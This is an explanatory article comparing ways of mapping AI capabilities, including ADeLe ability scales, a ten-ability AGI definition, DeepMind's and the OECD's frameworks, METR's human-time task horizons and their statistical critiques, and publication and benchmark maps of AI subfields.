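The record kept rising in all ten groups and passed level 5 in each. On the scales for the sciences, passing level 5 means having a better than even chance of answering graduate-level questions correctly. A straight line fit the records well in every group except attention and scan, the ability to find particular items in a mass of information. It is harder to say which group improved fastest, because that comparison requires a level to be the same size on every scale, and the only basis for assuming so is the rule of thumb about groups of people.

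Volume has a more natural unit, human working time. Except at the low end, each level stands for about ten times as much time as the level below, and level 5 means at least 16 hours. Steady progress up this scale therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

The records make progress look better than a full history would, because a line through successive records can never slope downwards, and if progress stopped, there would be no new points. The researchers also had no profiles for Claude models, and every test was text-only and without tools. Their finding is good evidence that no text-based ability was stuck during this period, but it provides little evidence about vision or long practical tasks.

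The profiles of the 15 models in the 2025 paper show more clearly which factors affected which abilities. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also did better at mind modelling, though only about 300 questions tested it. Gains from increasing size alone were shrinking. In both the Llama and the DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

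The August paper also includes a human reference based on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The reference is an imaginary student who correctly answers every question that at least a fifth of real 13- and 14-year-olds got right, with an ADeLe profile calculated from 183 questions. AI models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible. Real students are less consistent, since even strong ones miss some easy questions.

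### Ten equal shares

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. These are the paper's ten equally weighted abilities, with the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
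| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and still know it in later sessions, stayed at zero.

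Because each ability has an equal share of the total, that zero can lower it by at most 10 points. A system could score 90 while forgetting every conversation as soon as it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that its total would not show, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. It therefore gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 an overall score of zero and shows no improvement between them. If GPT-5 gained a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49 out of 100, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 58. Which score better reflects a system's ability depends on the job. Long-term memory may not matter to someone who wants a proof checked, but it does to someone who wants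 the system to work as a colleague.

Developers can also work around a missing ability. For example, a model that stores nothing between sessions can reread a long record of earlier ones or keep notes in a file. Software that supports this can greatly affect performance, as harnesses can on ARC-AGI-3, so a product may have some of an ability even if its underlying model scores zero on it.

### DeepMind's plan for human samples

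*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper's first author, Ryan Burnell, also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores.

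The Google DeepMind researchers propose a three-stage protocol. First, they would give a system many private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. Next, they would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might, for example, do better than 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

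So far, only the list and the protocol exist. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the human scores in them are illustrative. Useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but the researchers find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how weakness in a given faculty affects practical work. The plan's strength is that it would measure people and machines under the same conditions.

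Those conditions are hard to set because the researchers want to test whole systems, including built-in tools. If a system can search the web, a history quiz tests its searching rather than its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't measure memory.

### The OECD's expert scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Groups of specialists wrote nine scales, each with five levels, and judged where existing systems belonged on them. The OECD describes the indicators as a beta version.

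| Scale | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 3 | Major benchmarks for a sample of language tasks |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and judgements of 32 component skills |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Examples such as AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three benchmarks |
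| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Research literature, workshops and interviews |
| Problem solving | 1 to 3 | Examples of several kinds of system |

The quality of the evidence varies a great deal. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. They placed half of the sample at level 2, three applications at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected opinions on the component skills from the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o. For creativity, there was no comprehensive benchmark.

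The ratings are also dated, since they cover no model newer than GPT-4o. However, better models would not necessarily raise every rating. For problem solving, the experts wrote that language models could handle problems in everyday language, a level-3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. The levels depend mainly on how messy a problem is. Problems stated in conventional technical terms belong at level 2 or below, so a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would not by itself justify level 3, however hard the mathematics.

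A single level can also hide an uneven profile. The social interaction scale combines seven dimensions into one level, and both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, a robot dog, are at level 2. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

### How the four approaches compare

| | Who or what determines the rating | Where the scale runs out | Human comparison |
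|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | GPT-4o's ratings of questions and each model's answers | No fixed maximum, but no questions above level 5 | Students aged 13 and 14, in seven groups |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Test scores and ten equal weights | 10 points per ability | A well-educated adult as the standard |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Test scores and a human sample | The best person in the sample | Planned |
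| OECD | Expert panels | Level 5 | Part of the level descriptions |

Experts can assess a robot that has never taken a standard test, and policymakers can understand the levels without knowing statistics. But another panel of experts might reach a different verdict, and each update requires a new round of judgement. ADeLe's ratings are easier to repeat, and anyone can check them against results.

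The ADeLe Team says that its scales cannot saturate, because researchers can add harder levels without changing the existing ones. That is true of the scales, but the questions can still become too easy, and measurement above level 5 already depends on extrapolation. The other three approaches have a ceiling by design, which is reasonable for testing whether AI has reached human level but prevents them from tracking progress beyond that point.

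### Do human categories fit machines?

The four teams disagree about which human abilities make sense for AI. Zhou and colleagues think reasoning and comprehension do, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little about a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities 20 of their 100 points. Speed depends partly on hardware and the network, so a faster chip could raise a model's score without changing the model. Google DeepMind's researchers leave speed off their list of faculties for this reason, though they want evaluators to measure it separately.

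Factor analysis detects only differences between people, so a list that psychologists derived from human test scores can omit abilities that nearly all adults have, such as seeing whether two lines cross once or twice. The longer lists reduce this risk by drawing on other research. ADeLe's abilities come partly from studies of animals and AI, and Google DeepMind's include basic skills such as detecting edges and judging depth.

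A more fundamental objection is that these lists miss abilities that people don't have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives two existing examples, perceiving the world through lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and generating images directly. The paper says AI will certainly develop more abilities that fit none of its ten headings. A map with only human axes would show progress in such abilities only if it also improved performance on a human task.

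The main argument for using human categories is that they allow AI to be compared with people, which employers, governments and the public often want. The categories also describe what a system achieves rather than how, so a machine can score well on reasoning without thinking as a person does. It is useful to know when a system does badly on an ability most adults have, whatever else it can do. These are good reasons to include human abilities on a map, but not to leave everything else out. The comparison also depends on people taking the tests, and among these four projects the only direct comparison so far is with schoolchildren.

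Some machine abilities can be measured on the same axis as human ones. Language models take in text directly, without seeing letters on a page, but their understanding can be compared with a human reader's because both are doing the same task. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it would. Lidar has no human counterpart, so it would need its own axis, with measures such as range and accuracy instead of a human baseline.

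## Human completion time as a common unit

ADeLe's volume scale measures tasks in human working time. Researchers can use the same unit on other axes by estimating an AI system's 50% time horizon, the task length in human working time beyond which the system is more likely to fail than to succeed. Programming, competition mathematics, operating a computer and driving have no common score, but tasks in each can be measured by how many minutes they take people. Minutes have no maximum, unlike percentages, and readers need no statistics to understand them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach capability anchoring, because it ties an abstract ability score to something outside the test. The approach works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

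### From timed people to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first hires professionals in these fields, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each agent then tries each task several times, currently six, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

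$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings, and an 80% chance of success has log odds of 1.39, so $\beta$ is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57. The table compares GPT-5 with an invented model that has the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2.

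| Human time | GPT-5 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | Over 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 10% |

The invented model has an 80% horizon of about an hour, more than twice GPT-5's. In general, the two horizons differ by a factor of

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 2^{1.39/\beta}$$

The 50% horizon is about 5 times the 80% horizon at METR's average slope of 0.6, and about 47 times at a slope of 0.25. GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

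An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try therefore helps less than the 50% rate suggests.

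The 80% horizon also comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Suppose GPT-5's successor improved only on very long tasks, which raised its 50% horizon to 160 minutes and flattened the curve's slope to 0.45. Its fitted 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to 19, even though it was no worse at any task. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in a January note on the method's limitations and suggested a more flexible curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

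A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than the human on tasks they complete. The human is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, and would take longer than a regular employee. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by stringing tasks together, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

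### Horizons by domain in 2025

METR extended the method beyond its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It mostly used published benchmark scores and combined them with measurements or estimates of how long the tasks take people.

The best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME) and METR's own software tasks. These horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon on Mock AIME was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months.

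In March 2025 the horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than in the other domains (40 to 100 times, depending on the comparison). This was true both on OSWorld, where agents work from images of the screen, and on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure. The horizon was growing at a similar rate, however, so METR put computer use about two years behind. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold increase takes about 23 months. Clumsy mouse control is one possible cause of the gap. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined, though this may not explain the low scores on WebArena.

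Time horizons grew most slowly in driving, where METR found a doubling time of about 20 months. It used reports of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software travelled before a person took over. METR's method assumes a constant risk of failure, so if a person takes over every 60 minutes on average, the 50% horizon is $60 \ln 2$, or 42 minutes. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but lacked the data to include it, so this trend covers only Tesla and may lie well below the frontier.

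Only some of the human times came from a stopwatch:

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Timed attempts for about 146 of 170 tasks, estimates for the rest |
| GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' time annotations for each question |
| MATH | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions, 24 of them correct |
| Mock AIME | An assumed division of the 180-minute exam among its 15 questions |
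| LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for an engineer who already knows the code |
| OSWorld | Lengths of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Times taken from published records of attempts |
| Tesla | Distance driven, at assumed speeds of 30 and 60 mph |

The minutes also don't mean quite the same thing in each row. For OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME, METR lengthened the human times to allow for people who fail. It assumes that the hardest AIME question takes about 24 minutes and that only 10% of its reference group would solve it. Dividing 24 minutes by 10% gives about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam. METR made no such adjustment for its own tasks, because many people had failed them for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as lack of effort. It warns that this difference may make software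 horizons look short compared with the others.

Some benchmarks published only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6. If every task on a benchmark takes 20 minutes and a model scores 80%, that slope gives a horizon of 99 minutes, whereas a slope of 1.2 would give 45. When METR tried the same assumption on LiveCodeBench, where the slope is steeper, it overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

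The method does not work for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it. METR checked this with CG-Bench, which records the length of the relevant clips, and found that GPT-4o mini did hardly any worse when the clips were longer. People can also skip ahead in a video, so its length is not a good measure of how long a person needs to answer. METR recommends reporting a simple percentage score in such cases.

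Even sizeable errors in the human times would leave a large computer-use gap, but they could change the order of programming, mathematics and science. If METR's rule of thumb for LiveCodeBench were wrong by a factor of two, the benchmark's horizon would move by one doubling, which is enough to change its rank among its neighbours but far too little to close a 50-fold gap. METR also chose domains that already had benchmarks, and AI often does well in such domains. The comparison includes almost nothing from nursing or management, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

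### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people had been timed on only five of those 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. The top of that range is 2.1 doublings above the bottom, which is about nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

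METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), addressed the shortage with tasks estimated to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

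The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can pass METR's bar without its researchers wanting to use it. The improvement is real, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

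METR's measurements are difficult for two separate reasons. For very long tasks, the human times are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive. For tasks that require judgment, the harder part is deciding whether an answer is good. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, however many long tasks METR adds.

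Almost all tasks in the original suite are verifiable, meaning that a program can score them. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. OpenAI likewise reports lower success on work its employees assign. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons inferred from models' ECI values are 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work. AI is therefore likely to look unusually strong on the axis that METR measures best.

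### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to log human time with a curve that could flatten or steepen but never slope downwards. The fitted curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

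For example, suppose model A completes 50% of 4-minute tasks and 47% of 15-minute tasks, while model B completes 53% and 50%. B is only three percentage points better at each length, but its 50% time horizon is nearly four times as long. When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve on data they had not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their estimates did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The correction therefore changes the earlier part of the trajectory more than the recent part, but nobody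 knows whether the curve will have another flat stretch or a steep one for tasks lasting weeks.

They also compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores from their own statistical model, which aren't measured in minutes. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than METR's horizons matched their own improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, with labels in minutes that are only approximately right. This partly answers Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit. Minutes are a real unit of human work, but equal steps in minutes, or in doublings, aren't necessarily equal steps in AI capability.

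A second line of criticism concerns the human times themselves. METR treats each as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or one expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in a reanalysis published in late November. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
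|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Doubling times are robust to an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor, because it multiplies every horizon by that factor too. If all the times were twice as long, the trend line would move up by one doubling but keep the same slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR had happened to give its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than it appears. If correcting this error stretched the logarithm of human time by 20%, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 3.0 months. ErnestScribbler could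 not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured rate of progress. On METR's first suite, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or 4.0 doublings. On the enlarged suite, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings. Switching suites cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that only 14 tasks in the first suite lay between one and four hours, the range that the best models crossed in 2025. With so few tasks, a developer that happened to train a model on similar ones could noticeably lengthen its horizon.

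### Reading a path in human time

On a map with a logarithmic time axis for each domain, every doubling has the same length. If software and computer use both double every four months, software stays 50 times ahead, a lead of about two years, and the path runs diagonally, at equal speed along both axes. If driving doubles every 20 months, software's lead over it grows about fivefold each year, and the path leans towards the software axis. These comparisons depend mainly on growth rates, which are the best-supported part of the evidence, at least where the tasks stay the same and have reliable scores.

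Equal time horizons in two domains are harder to interpret. Two-hour horizons in mathematics and software may be based on different groups of people and different ways of treating human failures. Success rates may also fall more steeply with task length in one domain than in the other, so the two horizons could be far apart at 80% reliability. As with Deep Blue's victory at chess, a long horizon in one domain is also no guide to ability in another. Chess engines plausibly have horizons of years, since a person might need that long to find moves as good as theirs.

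Human completion time is also a poor measure of abilities whose difficulty has little to do with task length. Models that finish week-long software projects are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes a person less than a week. Adding longer arguments to the test would not necessarily make it harder or show how far the models fall short of people. For such abilities, comparing models' judgments directly with people's is more informative than measuring task length in hours.

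## Maps of AI research subfields

Game scores, benchmark results and time horizons mostly describe individual AI systems. Researchers can also chart the whole field, using subfields such as computer vision, language processing and robotics as the axes. Some of these maps record the best results in each subfield, some count papers, and some rely on experts' judgement. The choice matters because a subfield can attract thousands of papers without making much progress on its main problem.

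### Brundage's proposal

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, abilities or subfields in the middle, and individual tasks at the bottom. He wanted researchers to base the groupings on theory and evidence rather than simply adopt the existing subfields, whose boundaries partly reflect decades of idiosyncratic human decisions.

The subfields in this hierarchy also affect one another, as when advances in machine learning help language processing. Brundage suggested borrowing a model from the psychologist Han van der Maas, in which human abilities strengthen each other as they develop. In a simple version, ability $i$ settles at the level

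$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ is the effect of ability $j$ on it. Suppose language would reach 60 alone and vision would reach 40. If each ability raises the other by a quarter of its own level, they settle at about 75 and 59. If each lowers the other by a quarter, they settle at 53 and 27. Positive interactions could also explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together, even without a single general ability.

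Negative interactions represent the difficulty of combining abilities in one system without weakening them. Even if one program is good at language and another at perception, researchers may not be able to build a single program for a customer service job that needs both. To measure integration, researchers need tasks that require one system to use both abilities together.

Brundage also called for a map of research effort across AI, based on publications and funding, that researchers could compare with past rates of progress. His paper has no such data, but later projects have supplied some.

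### Algorithms and hardware in six domains

For the relationship between software and hardware, Brundage used estimates that Grace had published in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). The domains include some areas of computing outside AI:

| Domain | Measure | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Solving time | 5–15% a year in competitions | Fixed in the competition data |
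| Game playing | Chess: Elo rating | About 50 points a year for four decades | About half |
| | Go: handicap stones | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 more a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Effective speed | Varied | About half |
| Operations research | Speed on mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year | Excluded, since all ran on modern hardware |
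| Machine learning | Mostly accuracy | Steeply diminishing gains, but faster progress in some vision tasks | No overall estimate |

Overall, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. This ratio is easier to compare across domains than the measures themselves, because there is no common scale for comparing 50 Elo points with 5.5 digits.

Even within one domain, the choice of measure can determine whether progress seems to speed up. If a chess program's speed doubles at regular intervals, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly. Grace also points out that the usefulness of machine translation software can grow faster even as its accuracy improves more slowly, because a percentage point of accuracy is probably worth more at 90% than at 30%.

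The choice of problems also biases the results. Satisfiability solvers improved much faster on problems that researchers had picked in retrospect than in competitions, and Grace's physics examples came from people who wanted to show how much software had helped. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) reduced this bias by drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. Grace's machine-learning results are also out of date. AI Impacts, which reproduces them, noted in 2017 that progress had been faster since then.

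### Benchmark records as a map

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered far more of AI. They took 3,765 benchmarks for 947 vision and language tasks from Papers With Code, a public database of results. To put different metrics on one chart, they calculated how much each new record contributed to a benchmark's total improvement:

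$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ is the previous one, $A$ is the first result and $M$ is the latest record. If the records on a test were 50%, 60%, 65% and 90%, the three improvements would be 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. Each task has its own row on the map, time runs along the horizontal axis, and the colour of each mark shows the size of the improvement.

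This method shows when progress happened on each task, but not which task progressed most. The improvements on each benchmark add up to 1, so a benchmark where scores rose from 50% to 52% can look the same as one where they rose from 50% to 90%. Each new record also reduces the share of the total given to earlier improvements on the same benchmark.

In language processing, large improvements clustered around 2018 and 2019. In vision, intensive work on image classification began in 2013, and notable advances followed in 3D vision from 2016 and image generation from 2017. Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 record curves, from 654 benchmarks, by shape:

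| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Each of these curves had to include at least five results over at least a year, so the table leaves out most benchmarks that researchers tried once or twice and abandoned. Only about half of all the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

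Benchmark scores can plateau because the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the test's ceiling. A benchmark's age helps to distinguish these causes, since Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks are more often saturated. They also found that benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate, while keeping the test questions private made little difference.

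Papers With Code was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets and found record results in 14 of the papers. From this they estimated that the database contained about a third of all records. Because only 14 papers had record results, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival that began the following May.

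*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) traced about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the groups that produced them. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve its record. The progress of records on a benchmark therefore partly reflects which problems persistent groups chose to work on. Their choices may also be narrowing, since *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that research from 2015 to 2020 concentrated on fewer datasets over time, except in language processing.

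According to Stanford HAI's AI Index chart, by 2025 the best models had met or exceeded the human baseline on long-running tests of image classification and language understanding. They had reached or approached it in PhD-level science and competition mathematics, but were still below it in software engineering and computer use. Software engineering performance rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year. Computer-use accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance.

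The chart shows when AI reached human level on each test, but it is less useful for comparing how far AI has gone beyond that level. A perfect score is only 105% of the human baseline on a test where people score 95%, but 139% on one where they score 72%. The chart also has no line for robotics. Elsewhere in the report, Stanford HAI says robots succeed at 89.4% of simulated manipulation tasks in one benchmark but only 12% of household tasks.

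### From papers to clusters

A publication map can include subjects that have no benchmark. One current example is the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Map of Science*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology last updated in October 2026. It covers all the sciences, and users can filter it for AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains how the centre builds it:

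1. **Collect.** The centre combines public and private databases into a collection of over 287 million publications.
2. **Link.** It connects papers that cite each other and papers with similar titles and abstracts. An earlier version used only citations, and according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, some clusters mixed unrelated subjects because one paper happened to cite another.
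3. **Cluster.** An algorithm divides the resulting network into nearly 92,000 groups of closely connected papers, without anyone choosing the topics in advance.
4. **Name.** Each cluster used to have only a number and a list of keywords. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New update to the Map of Science* introduced readable titles and summaries.
5. **Follow growth.** Each cluster gets a rating for its growth over the past three years. A rating of 90 means that it grew faster than 90% of the others.

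The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* gives the cluster on the security and safety of language models a growth rating of 99.97. The Observatory's *Red-hot topics in AI research* used an older version of the map to find clusters with a growth rating of at least 90 and at least 2,000 papers in five years. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters qualified, and 21 of those were related to AI. Some of the 21 were about uses of AI in other fields, such as diagnosing plant diseases and monitoring batteries, so the count measures the spread of AI as well as research on AI itself.

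The map shows only one moment, and its clusters changed when the centre began to use text similarity. The new clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones, so the two versions cannot be compared directly to draw a trajectory. Fixed categories avoid this problem. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 into five established subfields. This allows comparisons between periods, but five categories are too broad to show a new topic emerging.

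Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, instead clustered papers from all years together. The study covers 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into 1,024 numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar numbers. Huang compressed these to 50 numbers per paper and searched for dense groups of at least 50 papers. This produced 113 topics, but a third of the papers belonged to none of them.

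Huang tracks each topic by its share of the year's submissions because ICLR grew from 1,012 submissions in 2018 to 11,663 in 2025. A topic whose share fell from 5% to 1% over that period would still have grown from 51 submissions to 117.

It is harder to identify what made a topic grow. Huang calls a paper a "topic initiator" if its topic's average share over the next three years is at least twice the average for the previous two. This depends only on the topic and the year, so every paper on that topic from that year qualifies, whether or not anyone read it. Huang reports that topics grew 7.55 times as much after initiator papers as after comparison papers, but the definition already requires the topic's average share to at least double. The result identifies growing topics but doesn't show which papers, if any, caused the growth.

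Forecasting growth has also been difficult. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* defines extreme growth as a rise of at least 8% a year in a cluster's share of all papers, or about 26% over three years. When the centre's original model predicted extreme growth, it was right only about 10% of the time. Slightly under 9% of clusters in the centre's historical data had extreme growth, so picking clusters at random might have done almost as well. The centre has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. The network did much better on historical data, but its first forecasts run to 2028.

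### More papers do not always mean more ability

A growing number of papers may mean that researchers are making progress, that the subject has become fashionable, or that the problem has turned out to be hard. Research on language-model security, for example, has a growth rating of 99.97. More people use language models, so the models' weaknesses matter more, and each new attack gives researchers something to study. The rating does not show whether the models are becoming safer.

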